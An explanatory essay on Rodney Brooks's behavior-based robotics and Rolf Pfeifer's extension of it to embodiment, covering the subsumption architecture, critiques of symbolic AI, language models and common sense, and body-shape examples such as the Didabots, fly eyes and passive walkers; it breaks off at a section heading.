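# Rolf Pfeifer, Rodney Brooks and behavior-based robotics

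## What was Brooks's new approach to AI, and how did Pfeifer come to it?

Behavior-based robotics builds robots from many simple behaviors that run at the same time, each connecting sensors to motors fairly directly. No central program keeps a model of the world or decides what the whole robot should do next. Rodney Brooks developed the method at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from the mid-1980s. He concluded from it that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) should first build complete robots that cope with ordinary surroundings, and turn to reasoning afterwards. Rolf Pfeifer, a Swiss computer scientist who led the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory of the University of Zurich from 1987 to 2014, took up this argument and later extended it from the programs that control a robot to the shape and materials of its body.

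### Classical AI and the robot Shakey

Pfeifer and Brooks both argued against classical AI, which treats intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by rules. A classical robot works in a cycle that Pfeifer called sense-think-act and Brooks called sense-model-plan-act. The robot takes in data from its sensors, recognizes objects, enters them in an internal model of its surroundings, searches that model for a plan that leads to the goal, and only then moves. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the division into sensing, planning and execution as the dominant view in AI when Brooks entered the debate.

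Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, set the pattern around 1970. Brooks explains how it worked in his 1991 survey, *New Approaches to Robotics*. A user typed a goal on a teletype. A separate computer analyzed pictures from Shakey's television camera and added what it found to a description of the rooms in formal logic. A planning program named STRIPS derived a sequence of actions from that description, and other routines turned the actions into movements. Shakey could find its way from room to room and push large blocks, but its builders had made the task much easier by keeping the rooms bare and carefully lit. Dark rubber baseboards marked the line between wall and floor, and the faces of each block were different colors, so that the vision program could find the edges.

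Even so, Shakey and the robots that followed it were extremely slow. One pass through the cycle could take one to five minutes, or longer. Brooks (1991) points out in *Intelligence Without Reason* that most of the computing went into perception and building the model, and rather little into planning or acting. The robots also depended on their surroundings staying still. Shakey's experimenters did let a "gremlin" secretly move a block, though usually only once in a run of many hours. A similar robot at Stanford, the Cart, lost track of its position when shadows moved with the sun.

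### Brooks's argument

Brooks had worked with these methods himself. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1981, according to the career note printed with *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), and counted one of his own early vision systems among the classical demonstrations. His complaint was partly about how the field had divided its labor. Computer vision, robotics and AI had what Brooks called an "intellectual pact" about what each could assume the others would one day deliver. AI researchers could go on writing programs that reasoned over full three-dimensional descriptions of a scene, on the assumption that vision researchers would supply them. Hardly anyone connected the parts to find out whether they would work together. Brooks therefore called for complete creatures, because only a whole robot with real sensors, in an environment that nobody had simplified for it, could show whether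 a theory of one part of intelligence worked.

Brooks argued that a robot cannot get a complete internal model of its surroundings from real sensors, and does not need one to act competently because it can look again. The slogan was that the world is its own best model. In the 1991 papers, Brooks used the terms situatedness and embodiment to explain this approach. Situatedness means that a robot deals with the here and now through its sensors, not with an abstract description. Embodiment means that it has a body, so its actions immediately change what it senses. Brooks gave an example of each without the other. An airline reservation system is situated, since its responses change with every request, but it has no body. A spray-painting robot in a factory has a body but is not situated, because it repeats the same motions whatever is in front of it.

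Brooks's approach is easy to overstate. In 1986 he rejected the use of a single model through which every sensor reading has to pass before the robot can move. But he still listed map making among the things a useful robot must do, and held that the robot must model the world in three dimensions. By 1991 he was arguing openly against complete world models, yet in the same year he reported that recent behavior-based robots used representations, plans and goals without a central store of symbols.

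Brooks also argued from evolutionary history that AI researchers should start with insects, an argument Pfeifer and Bongard (2006) retell in *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*. Single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, and insects 100 million years after that. Mammals followed 250 million years ago, the immediate predecessors of the great apes 18 million, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Since evolution took some three billion years to reach insects and a fraction of that to get from insects to humans, Brooks reasoned, moving, sensing and staying alive are probably the hard part, and expert reasoning comes comparatively easily once they are in place. The argument is persuasive as a guide to what AI had neglected but weaker as a measure of difficulty, because natural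 selection was not directed at intelligence, and the time it took to produce a trait need not match the effort an engineer would need.

### The subsumption architecture in three layers

Brooks first described the method in a journal in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). A classical designer divides the controller into stages, from sensing to motor control, and the robot cannot run until every stage exists. Brooks divided it into levels of competence, each something the robot can do once that level is built. He built and debugged the lowest level, left it unchanged, and added the next one on top. He listed eight levels, from avoiding contact with objects to reasoning about how objects behave. The lowest three are enough to show the principle.

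Level 0 makes the robot avoid obstacles. The robot's sonar returns points where something reflects sound. The program treats each point as the source of a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance, and adds up the forces. If the total is large enough, the robot moves in the direction of the combined force. With this layer alone, the robot stays put in an open space and retreats from anyone who walks up to it.

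Level 1 makes the robot wander. It supplies a heading, which the program treats as a pull and combines with the pushes from obstacles, so the robot moves around the room while avoiding the furniture. The new layer's commands have to replace those from level 0, so Brooks ran a wire from the new layer into an existing wire of the old one. Messages on the added wire can replace the original messages, which he called suppression, or only block them, which he called inhibition. On his later walking robot, the effect lasted two clock ticks, less than a tenth of a second, so a higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control.

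Level 2 makes the robot explore by picking out a distant place that looks reachable and heading for it. The designer of this layer writes nothing about obstacles, because the layers below already handle them. If somebody steps into the robot's path as it heads for a far doorway, the exploring layer continues to supply the same heading. The sonar echoes from the person add a push to one side, so the robot swerves, then returns to its heading as the push fades. The controller does this without identifying a person or revising a plan. If the exploring layer fails to produce a result in time, its messages stop and the robot goes back to wandering.

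The layers are built from networks of small, simple processors. These share no memory, run without a common clock, and send one another short messages that sometimes get lost. Brooks first demonstrated the scheme on a robot named Allen, which steered towards a chosen goal while its lower layer kept it clear of moving people. He stressed that both layers used the same kind of machinery, although one reacted to immediate conditions and the other pursued a goal. The layers are less separate than they look in the diagrams, because a new layer has to tap into the internal wiring of an older one. What the numbers on those wires mean depends entirely on how the designer built the sender and the receiver.

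### How Genghis walked

Brooks took the idea much further with the six-legged robot Genghis, since walking looks like a task that needs a coordinator. *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes the robot as about 35 centimeters long and weighing a kilogram. Each leg has two motors, one to swing it back and forth and one to raise and lower it. The controller consists of 57 small machines, each with a few registers, timers and internal states. Brooks added them in stages without changing what already worked.

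At the first stage two machines per leg hold the motors in a set position, and the robot stands. Walking then comes out of a few reflexes:

- Whenever a leg is up, a machine belonging to that leg sends it down.
- Whenever a leg is up, another machine swings it forward.
- A single shared machine adds up the swing angles of all six legs, counting forward as positive and backward as negative, and nudges the legs so that the sum returns to zero.

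When a leg lifts, it swings forward, and the sum of the angles becomes positive. The shared machine responds by commanding the legs to move back a little. The raised leg's own reflex suppresses this command, but the legs on the ground follow it and push the body forward. Then the raised leg comes down. Brooks added another shared machine that triggers the legs to lift in a fixed order. If it triggers three legs at once every 1.2 seconds, the robot walks with the alternating tripod gait familiar from insects. If it triggers a different leg every 0.4 seconds, a ripple runs from the back legs to the front. This basic walker needs 32 of the 57 machines, five for each leg and the two shared ones.

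The remaining machines handle rough ground and respond to people. Some reduce the force on a leg when it is too high, usually because the leg has landed on an obstacle. On a test course with one obstacle five centimeters high, this cut the standard deviation of the robot's pitch readings from 3.592 to 2.325, and two more machines for steep pitching reduced it to 1.921. Signals from the whiskers make the front legs step higher. The robot stands still until its infrared sensors detect something warm moving nearby, and a last machine then shortens the backward swing of the legs on one side so that the robot turns towards the movement. As a result, the robot follows a slow-walking person, although most of its machines only move legs and no message between them refers to following.

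Brooks offered Genghis as an existence proof, and it does show that a robot can walk with very limited central coordination, but no more than that. The robot still has two shared machines, one of which sets the rhythm for all six legs. The figures come from one obstacle and 12 seconds of readings, with no conventionally controlled walker for comparison. Brooks criticized classical robotics for using demonstrations in place of controlled experiments, but Genghis is also a demonstration.

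### Pfeifer's route to the new AI

Pfeifer was born in Zurich in 1947. Before working on robots, he studied physics and mathematics, took a doctorate in computer science at ETH Zurich, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, and spent three years as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon and Yale. At Carnegie Mellon he learned classical AI where two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, worked. He took up the Zurich chair in 1987.

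Pfeifer wrote a great deal about why AI had to change but, it seems, very little about his own change of mind. The preface to *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*, where he might have described it, instead covers the lay audiences at his lectures and the aims of the book. In 1989 he co-edited a volume called *Connectionism in Perspective*. Connectionism models the mind with networks of simple units, loosely inspired by the brain, that learn from examples. By 1992 he was publishing with Paul Verschure on the design of autonomous agents, and in 1993 he published on "cheap designs" for robot navigation. These publications suggest that he moved from symbolic AI to neural networks and then, around 1990, to robots, after Brooks's first papers had appeared.

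Pfeifer's direct ties with Brooks, as far as they can be dated, came later. He was at some point a visitor at MIT's AI laboratory, where Brooks worked. In the mid-1990s the two edited a special issue of the journal *Robotics and Autonomous Systems* on the "Practice and Future of Autonomous Agents". Pfeifer's 1996 paper, written while the issue was in press, lists contributions to it on the mathematics of adaptive behavior, robots designed by artificial evolution, and navigation, and one by Pfeifer and his colleague Christian Scheier on how sensing and movement work together. Brooks later wrote the foreword to *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think*.

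### How Pfeifer told the history

Pfeifer told the story of the field several times over two decades, and Brooks's place in it shifted. In the 1996 paper he describes three paradigms: symbol processing, connectionism and "New AI", which he also calls behavior-based AI and defines as the study of physical systems that interact with the real world on their own. (The roboticist Maes, in *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence*, dates the new wave from 1985 but does not restrict it to robots.) Pfeifer discusses connectionism at length as the middle stage. He credits it with robustness and learning, then uses NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, to show its limits. People chose the letters that went in and the sound features that came out, and the network's output had no effect on its next input. It had no more contact with the world than a classical program, so it had the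 same difficulty giving symbols a meaning.

In this version Brooks is one contributor among many. Pfeifer cites him for the point that a robot's tasks should suit its body and surroundings, for the idea of loosely connected parallel processes, and for the humanoid robot Cog, which he considers a well-balanced design. But Pfeifer takes the distinction between a behavior and its mechanism from William Clancey, the idea of designing for emergence from Luc Steels, and much of the case against detailed planning from Lucy Suchman and from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores.

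Three years later, Pfeifer gives Brooks a more prominent place. In *The Study of Intelligence*, the opening chapter of their textbook, Pfeifer and Scheier (1999) call him one of the founders of the field and his 1986 paper "seminal". They say the break with the classical approach came because researchers who tried to build robots along classical lines found that even moving around and fetching objects was extremely hard. Pfeifer and Bongard call Brooks "one of the first promoters" of embodied intelligence in their main text, and go further in the acknowledgments, where they thank him for having started the field in the first place.

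Pfeifer and Bongard's history of AI is also the most dramatic of Pfeifer's versions, but its sequence does not quite match the dates. In their account, classical AI begins at the Dartmouth conference of 1956 and booms. Then the companies selling expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, go bankrupt, neural networks raise hopes and disappoint, and Brooks proposes the paradigm shift the field needs. But Pfeifer and Bongard put the bankruptcies towards the end of the 1980s, and Brooks published the subsumption architecture in 1986, the same year as the best-known book of the neural-network revival. Behavior-based robotics therefore developed alongside neural networks, during the expert-systems boom. The sequence from classical AI to neural networks to behavior-based robotics fits Pfeifer's own path better than the field's.

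A third account, in Hoffmann and Pfeifer's *Robots as powerful allies for the study of embodied cognition* (2018), traces Brooks's approach to Grey Walter and Valentino Braitenberg and leaves out connectionism. Walter built simple electronic machines that responded to light and described them in a 1953 book. Braitenberg later designed imaginary two-wheeled vehicles whose sensors connect straight to their motors. According to the paper, Brooks "picked up" this line of work and added an explicit attack on internal representation, which most of cognitive science then took for granted, and an architecture that stacks many sensor-motor couplings in layers.

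Brooks writes that a number of people began to rethink the organization of intelligence around 1984, and he names two groups besides his own. Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, held that most daily activity is routine and involves little planning. They wrote a program that played a video game by keeping track of things like the nearest opponent, without giving each opponent a name. Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling, at the successor to the institute that had built Shakey, showed that a designer can specify a robot's goals in formal logic and then compile them into a form that lets the robot run without handling symbols. Neither group appears in Pfeifer and Bongard's history of AI. All three groups ended up with networks of simple elements between sensors and motors, so it is hard to credit the change to Brooks alone. But Brooks's work, unlike that of the other two groups,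 led to a long line of physical robots, and Pfeifer wanted to study intelligence by building robots.

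## Which objections to symbolic AI did Pfeifer share with Brooks?

Pfeifer and Brooks shared four main objections to classical AI. Its robots were too slow, and they could not keep their internal models up to date. The symbols in those models meant nothing to the robots, and the programs had little contact with the situations they were supposed to deal with. Brooks made these objections in his papers of 1990 and 1991, and Pfeifer covered the same points in 1996. Most of them originated with other researchers. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, for example, had described the difficulty of modeling change in 1969, and Pfeifer refers readers to Stevan Harnad on the meaning of symbols. The overlap alone does not show that Pfeifer got any particular objection from Brooks.

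### Slowness and the frame problem

Classical robots such as Shakey spent most of their time on perception and model building. Brooks also objected that the reasoning programs of classical AI were slow because they relied on search. A planning program tries out possible sequences of actions, and their number grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Researchers could overlook this because each new generation of computers let them search a larger space, which felt like progress. Brooks contrasted these programs with the brain, whose neurons work at no more than about 1,000 steps per second. Whatever a person does in a fraction of a second can therefore involve only a short chain of steps, although a great many neurons may work at each one. Brooks's own controllers likewise had many short paths from sensors to motors.

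Pfeifer made the same point more briefly, arguing that symbol-processing programs are typically too slow on real robots and that planners face exponentially many possibilities even in a virtual world with clear rules. Of the four objections, this one depends most on the hardware of its time. Self-driving cars now update detailed models of the street many times a second, although faster computers do not eliminate exponential growth.

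The frame problem is harder to solve with better hardware. It is the difficulty of keeping a model of a changing world up to date when the program has to state or deduce what each event changes and what it leaves unchanged. Brooks gave it only a few lines, remarking that a pure symbol system cannot assume anything that nobody has stated explicitly. Pfeifer explained it at more length. A program that assumes things stay as they are unless a rule specifies otherwise needs a rule for ice cubes melting in the sun, and another for a cup moving when somebody moves its saucer. There is no obvious end to such rules, or to the inferences a program can draw from them.

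Pfeifer illustrated this with a story by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A robot named R1 has to get its battery out of a room before a bomb goes off. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too, but R1 has not worked out that pulling the wagon will also bring the bomb. The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its actions. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 finishes proving that pulling the wagon out will not change the color of the walls. Their last attempt, R2D1, can tell relevant implications from irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, listing thousands of irrelevant implications to ignore, when the bomb goes off.

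Brooks avoided having to maintain such a model by designing robots without one. His laboratory's robot Herbert, which collected empty soda cans from offices, kept no information for longer than three seconds. As Brooks describes it, the behavior that lined Herbert up with a can sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when sensors on the wheels showed that the robot had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. If a person held out a can, the hand grasped it in the same way, without any program having to update a record of where the can was.

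Pfeifer agreed that a robot can often look instead of reasoning, but he was more cautious than Brooks about what this achieves. He thought designers could not eliminate the frame problem, but could avoid making it worse by not giving a robot models more elaborate than its sensors and motors can use. His caution seems right, because looking again can replace updating a model but not foresight. Collecting soda cans doesn't require such foresight, but R1 has to work out, before it pulls the wagon, that the bomb will move with it, because afterwards may be too late.

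### Symbols without meaning, programs without a situation

The symbol grounding problem concerns how the symbols in a program come to mean anything. A classical program defines a symbol by its links to other symbols, which it defines by further links. Brooks argued that this regress has to stop somewhere, and that only a physical connection to the world can stop it. He also pointed out that the right description depends on the task, which means that whoever picks the symbols has already done part of the thinking. In a well-known planning puzzle, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the program's world consists of boxes, bananas and what is above what. Brooks observed that a program that has to decide whether the bananas are rotten would need quite a different description.

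Pfeifer asked who interprets a system's symbols. The price of a product in a database has meaning because the people who use the database know what prices are. Computer science had been able to ignore the question because there was always a person to do the interpreting. An autonomous robot has nobody to interpret for it, so any symbols it has must get their meaning from its own interactions with the world.

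Both men expected the symbol grounding problem to disappear without being solved. Brooks reported that once he committed to connecting everything to sensors and motors, the need for traditional symbols soon faded. Pfeifer called the problem an artifact of symbolic systems. But he put more weight than Brooks on learning, and wanted robots to form categories by handling things, as infants do. Most of Brooks's early robots were physically connected to the world, but a designer had wired in their behaviors and decided which signals should matter.

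Pfeifer also included learning in his definition of situatedness. Like Brooks, he held that a situated agent deals with the world from its own point of view and relies more on the current situation than on detailed plans. He added that the agent draws on its own past experience, so its behavior changes over time. He gave the example of a robot sent to collect uranium ore in unknown terrain. Its sensor readings depend largely on what it is doing at that moment, and nobody is there to point out which patterns matter.

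Pfeifer readily accepted that most computer systems are not situated and do not need to be, since people use their output. The objection therefore applies only to classical AI as an account of agents that act on their own. *Intelligence without Robots*, a published reply to Brooks, narrows it further by arguing that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that researchers can study complete agents there with less cost and effort than robots require. Brooks had already conceded part of this with his example of the airline reservation system, which is situated but has no body, so his case for robots has to rest on grounding.

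### Simon's ant and the "category error"

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of classical AI, once described an ant crossing a beach. The ant may be doing little more than heading roughly for home and turning aside whenever something blocks its way. The obstacles on the beach make its path full of twists, so someone who saw only the path might credit the ant with a complicated plan.

Pfeifer used the ant to explain a problem he called the frame-of-reference problem. An ant's path is behavior, and behavior always arises from the interaction between an agent and its surroundings, so nobody can infer the mechanism inside the ant from the path's shape. Pfeifer called it a "category error" to treat a description of the behavior as a description of the mechanism.

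Brooks drew much the same lesson as Pfeifer from Simon's ant. He added that Simon had suggested the lesson might also hold for people, but within two pages had narrowed human behavior to arithmetic puzzles with letters for digits. Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, appeared to plan paths and build maps but did neither. It returned to its starting point by following rules such as turning left after going south through a door, with one set of rules for when its hand was empty and another for when it held a can.

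Pfeifer also applied the term "category error" to a popular compromise in which a behavior-based system handles movement and a symbolic program on top does the reasoning. The behavior-based system sorts the world by what the robot's sensors and movements can tell apart, while the program's symbols sort it by the designer's concepts. For example, a robot might learn to separate the pegs it can pick up from those it cannot. A programmer who then adds a planner with the symbols "small peg" and "large peg" is assuming that the robot's distinction is the same as a person's, although the robot's depends on its gripper. Pfeifer did not object to engineers using such a combination if it worked, but he predicted that it would teach cognitive science nothing interesting.

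Brooks's objection to these combinations was more practical. He thought that the reactive part improves performance a little and that the limitations of the reasoning part appear somewhat later. Pfeifer's argument is more fundamental because it identifies a mismatch that better engineering of either part would not remove. But it does not show that the mismatch is impossible to overcome. Symbols could in principle develop from categories that the robot has learned for itself, and Pfeifer and Bongard later asked how something discrete, like symbol processing, can arise in a continuous physical system as it develops.

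### Why neural networks were not enough

Connectionism looked like a way to avoid symbols altogether. One of its successes was NETtalk, which Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg described in 1987. Pfeifer fully acknowledged its robustness. Randomly changing the strengths of its connections, or removing some of them, had little effect on its pronunciation. It also handled words that were not in its training data. Some of the units between its input and output came to switch on for vowels and off for consonants, a distinction that nobody had programmed and that people called emergent.

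Pfeifer thought the distinction between vowels and consonants was already in the data. NETtalk's designers had described every speech sound by a set of features. His colleague Paul Verschure had shown that only about 5 percent of the features for vowels were also used for consonants, and vice versa. With so little overlap, the network could hardly fail to separate the two groups.

The objection also applied to networks that learn without being given the right answers. Teuvo Kohonen's "neural phonetic typewriter" sorted 10-millisecond snippets of speech into classes that it formed itself. Pfeifer called this an important step in the right direction. But the designer had still selected the speech samples to cover the possible sounds and processed them beforehand, whereas a robot in unknown terrain gets no such collection of patterns.

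Brooks agreed that most neural networks were neither situated nor embodied. He listed Sejnowski and Rosenberg's 1987 work on NETtalk among the few exceptions, but noted that all of these needed extensive extra machinery to connect them to the world. Pfeifer's view fits Brooks's own definition better, since NETtalk's output did not affect its input.

Pfeifer also predicted that NETtalk, even if improved, would never reach human-like performance, because its symbols had no grounding. He was right about where NETtalk's categories came from, but wrong that this would limit how well such a network could speak. Neural networks without bodies now read text aloud in voices that listeners struggle to tell from human ones.

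### Did they disagree about representation?

Classical AI had a fairly exact idea of what a representation is. Pfeifer quotes Allen Newell's formula:

decode[encode(T)(encode(X))] = T(X)

Here X is a situation in the world, such as a cup on a table, and T is something that changes it, such as moving the cup to a shelf. The program encodes the situation as an internal description and the act as an internal operation. It applies the operation to the description and decodes the result. If the representation is good, the result matches what happens when somebody moves the cup.

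Brooks wanted to do without representation. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, divided a robot into activities that each deal with the world directly and pass little information to one another. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, points out that Brooks did not directly define "representation". He gave the example of a chair reduced to the facts that a person can sit on it and stand on it. Brooks also held that representations appear "only in the eye or mind of the observer", a line that William Rapaport quotes in his notes on Brooks's paper. This view is close to Pfeifer's frame-of-reference problem.

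But Brooks did not stick to this usage. In 1990 he wrote of the "internal representation" in his first robot, Allen, meaning that it treated sonar echoes as repulsive forces. In 1991 he rejected as invalid the criticism that he allowed no representation at all, and pointed to Toto, a robot by his student Maja Mataric that built maps of offices. Each landmark on Toto's map was a small piece of the controller, linked to the pieces for neighboring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer excited the piece for that place. The excitation spread from neighbor to neighbor until it reached the piece for Toto's current position, where it indicated which way to go. Brooks was happy to call this a representation, since no central program stored or consulted it.

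Pfeifer kept the term "representation" but argued that it is a property of a complete agent, because no one can interpret the activity in a network without knowing how the sensors and motors work and where they sit on the body. If an engineer swaps the wires from a robot's left and right obstacle sensors, the network is unchanged, but activity that used to go with an obstacle on the left now goes with one on the right, and the robot steers into obstacles.

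Pfeifer and Brooks differed over representation mostly in wording. Both rejected a central store of symbols, and Pfeifer's account allows for a map like Toto's. Brooks had also said that the meaning of a message depends on how the designer built its sender and receiver, and Pfeifer extended this idea to the sensors, the motors and the body. Two critics of Brooks suggest that the word "representation" mattered less than he thought. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, argues that if a state represents whatever it reliably varies with, then Brooks accepts representations too. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, finds as much or as little representation in Brooks's systems as in traditional AI, and thinks the difference is that Brooks rejected central control. In Pfeifer's version, however, the same network may represent something else in a different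 body, a consequence that Brooks did not draw out.

### Common sense and the machines that learned from text

Both men applied their objections to symbolic AI's treatment of common sense. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began CYC, a project to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand, as statements and rules. Lenat hoped the program would eventually learn by reading. Brooks expected its builders to keep searching for more basic facts until the system had some form of embodiment.

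Pfeifer and Bongard were equally doubtful. They noted that Lenat had predicted in 1991 that CYC would learn by reading by the mid-1990s, which it did not. They were surprised that some researchers still thought common sense required essentially only a large collection of statements and rules of inference, citing a $400,000 contract that DARPA, the US military's research agency, had awarded in 2004 for a machine that could learn only by reading text. They thought common sense requires interaction with the real world. Understanding the word "drinking", for instance, draws on thirst, the feel of liquid in the throat, and the annoyance of spilling wine on a new suit. They knew of no artificial system that could deal flexibly with such knowledge.

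Large language models now do so. They learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing, and in 2026 they routinely explain why a guest with wine on a new suit is upset, what might get the stain out and what the host could say. Many also learn from images and from the results of their own actions, but earlier models that learned from text alone could already answer such questions.

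Pfeifer and Bongard were right that a list of statements with rules of inference would not be enough, since language models do not store what they learn in that form. But they treated learning from text and storing statements as one project, and so ruled out both. They also called predictions based on growing computing power "fundamentally flawed", but computing power turned out to be a large part of what made language models possible.

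Pfeifer had a reply available, because he had long distinguished building useful systems from understanding natural intelligence. In 1996 he wrote that his design principles made sense only for people mainly interested in understanding. Lungarella, Iida, Pfeifer and colleagues (2007) likewise wrote in *50 Years of Artificial Intelligence* that the classical approach had produced many useful applications but had not contributed significantly to the understanding of natural intelligence. On this view, a language model is very useful but does not explain how people acquire common sense. Children acquire it before they can read, and from far less language than such a model is trained on.

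The reply works for the claim about people, but not for the claim Pfeifer and Bongard had made about machines, that common sense as such requires interaction with the world. They had used the failures of CYC and of speech programs as evidence against the classical theory of intelligence, so they could not fairly dismiss a success as mere engineering. Under their own method of "understanding by building", a machine that handles everyday situations without a body is evidence that this ability does not need one.

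Pfeifer's analysis of NETtalk suggests a better defense. He argued that the network's categories were grounded in the experience of its designers. Language models learn from text written by people who have been thirsty and have spilled wine, so the models may be drawing on the bodily experience of others. This is plausible but weaker than the thesis Pfeifer and Bongard defended, because it requires that somebody had a body for the knowledge to exist, but not that the system using it has one.

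## What did Pfeifer add by treating the body's shape and materials as part of intelligence?

Brooks mainly redesigned the controller. He asked how simple parallel behaviors could run a given robot body without a central model. Pfeifer asked how much of the task the body itself could do. In *New Robotics* (2005), Pfeifer, Iida and Bongard complained that much of the work on adaptive robots was still about programming. In their experience, designers often get cheaper and more robust robots when they design the whole robot and not only its program. They were interested in how a body's shape and materials change the amount and kind of processing left for the controller. They thought it trivial to say that intelligence requires a body, since everyone who works with robots accepts that.

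Brooks had come close to this idea in 1991, in *Intelligence Without Reason*. He gave two main reasons for building physical robots: to test theories in the real world and to ground symbols. Any body with working sensors and motors would serve both purposes, whatever its shape. But he also wrote that a robot's intelligence comes partly from the way its sensors transform signals and from its physical coupling with the world. He noted that insects with the right sensors can often get by with very little neural processing. Still, he did not turn this idea into a method, and his principles for organizing a robot's intelligence were nearly all about the network of processors.

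### Robots that tidy up by avoiding obstacles

The Didabots show how much a robot's behavior can depend on where a sensor is placed. The ethologist René te Boekhorst and the engineer Marinus Maris built these small wheeled robots in Pfeifer's laboratory in the 1990s. Each has two infrared sensors, at the front left and front right, which detect objects within about 20 centimeters. If a sensor detects something, the robot turns towards the other side. Otherwise it drives straight ahead.

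The experimenters put several Didabots into a walled arena with Styrofoam cubes scattered over the floor. A robot turns away from any cube it detects on its left or right. But its sensors are farther apart than a cube is wide, so a cube straight ahead falls between them and triggers neither. The robot pushes that cube until it slips off to one side or another cube comes within range of a sensor. If it detects another cube, the robot turns away and leaves the two together, which makes a third more likely to end up beside them. Over time most of the cubes gather in one or two clusters, and a few end up against the walls, where the experimenters counted them as lost.

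According to Pfeifer and Bongard, if the left sensor is moved farther towards the front, the robot detects a cube straight ahead and turns away from it, so no clusters form, even though the program and the arena are the same. This comparison isolates the effect of the body better than most robot demonstrations do. It also illustrates the frame-of-reference problem, because people who watch the robots usually say that they are cleaning up, but the program contains no instructions for cleaning.

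The result also depends on the surroundings. The cubes have to be the right size and light enough to push, the floor has to be flat and give the wheels some grip, and walls have to keep the robots in. It is also unclear how a designer would arrive at such a robot. The clusters are easy to explain afterwards, but few people who wanted cubes in clusters would start with a program for avoiding obstacles. Pfeifer and Bongard concede that designing for indirect effects like this is still an art.

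### How a fly's eye saves a calculation

With the fly's eye it is possible to write down the calculation that the body makes unnecessary. When a fly passes a tree, the tree moves slowly across its field of view while it is still far ahead, and much faster when it is alongside. Suppose the fly moves in a straight line at speed v, and a point on the tree lies at a distance d to the side of that line. Let θ be the angle between the fly's heading and the direction of the point. The point is then d/sin θ away from the fly. Only the part of the fly's motion at right angles to its line of sight, v·sin θ, makes the point move across the eye. Dividing this speed by the distance gives the point's angular speed:

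(v·sin θ) / (d/sin θ) = (v/d)·sin²θ

When the point is directly to the side, at 90 degrees, sin²θ is 1, so the point moves at v/d. At 30 degrees, sin²θ is one quarter, so the point moves a quarter as fast.

A fly's compound eye consists of many small units called facets, and the fly can detect motion from the time a point of light takes to pass from one facet to the next. If the facets were evenly spaced, this would take four times as long at 30 degrees from the direction of flight as at 90, so the fly would need differently tuned circuits for different parts of the eye. But Nicolas Franceschini and his colleagues in Marseille found that a housefly's facets are packed more densely towards the front. In the ideal case, the spacing would shrink in proportion to sin²θ, where θ is the angle from the direction of flight, so facets 4 degrees apart at the side would be 1 degree apart at 30 degrees.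 The point would then take equally long to cross every gap, and the same type of motion detector could serve the whole eye. The crossing time would depend only on the distance to the object divided by the fly's speed, so a fly at constant speed could keep its distance from an object by keeping that time constant.

No real eye can fit the formula exactly, because the spacing would have to shrink to zero straight ahead. Pfeifer and his co-authors acknowledged that the argument also assumes straight flight.

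*The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition* (Hoffmann and Pfeifer, 2012) describes the Eyebot, a robot that Lukas Lichtensteiger and Peter Eggenberger built in Zurich to find out whether changes to an eye alone could solve a task. The robot had 16 thin tubes, each with a light sensor at its inner end and a motor to turn it. It had to keep a minimum sideways distance from a vertical light. An evolutionary program, which tries variations and keeps the better ones, adjusted the angles of the tubes, while the motion detectors stayed the same for every pair of tubes.

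The robot solved the task after about five hours. *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition* (Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez, 2006) shows the final arrangement from three runs, and in all three the tubes are denser towards the front. Three runs are not many, but the pattern is consistent with the housefly and with the geometry.

### Walking down a slope without a motor

Pfeifer's favorite example of what a body can do without a controller was the passive dynamic walker, which the engineer Tad McGeer described in 1990. It is a set of mechanical legs that walks down a gentle slope without motors, sensors or a computer. One leg swings forward from the hip like a pendulum, while the hip moves over the standing leg like an upside-down pendulum. Gravity supplies the energy. The lengths of the leg segments, the distribution of weight and the shape of the feet determine the rhythm.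 McGeer's machine had four legs to keep it from falling sideways. In 2001 Steve Collins and his colleagues built a version with two legs, soft heels and arms that swing opposite to the legs.

The walker can also recover from a small nudge. Its next steps bring it back towards its regular gait, an effect engineers call self-stabilization. But the walker works only on certain slopes, and a soft rug is enough to stop it.

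Collins and his colleagues reported in 2005 on walkers that use small power sources in place of the slope. The robots from Cornell and Delft have sensors only for contact with the ground, and their controllers do little more than switch motors on or off once per step. To compare walkers of different sizes, engineers divide the mechanical work done by the motors or muscles by the walker's weight times the distance it covers. Hoffmann and Pfeifer give these estimates:

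| Walker | Mechanical work per unit of weight and distance |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 0.08 |
| Honda's humanoid Asimo | 1.6 |

By this measure Asimo did 20 to 30 times as much work as the other two robots to carry the same weight the same distance. Its controller planned the path of every joint and used stiff, powerful motors to make the joints follow it. But the figures leave out the electricity that a robot's motors waste and its computers use. Asimo could also climb stairs, open doors and push a cart, which the simpler robots could not. The comparison shows how much energy a robot can save by letting its legs swing freely on flat ground, but not whether a robot as versatile as Asimo could save as much. Pfeifer and colleagues saw no reason in principle why such a robot could not let its legs swing freely to some extent, since a person's leg also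 swings forward largely without muscle power.

### Puppy, a running robot with springs

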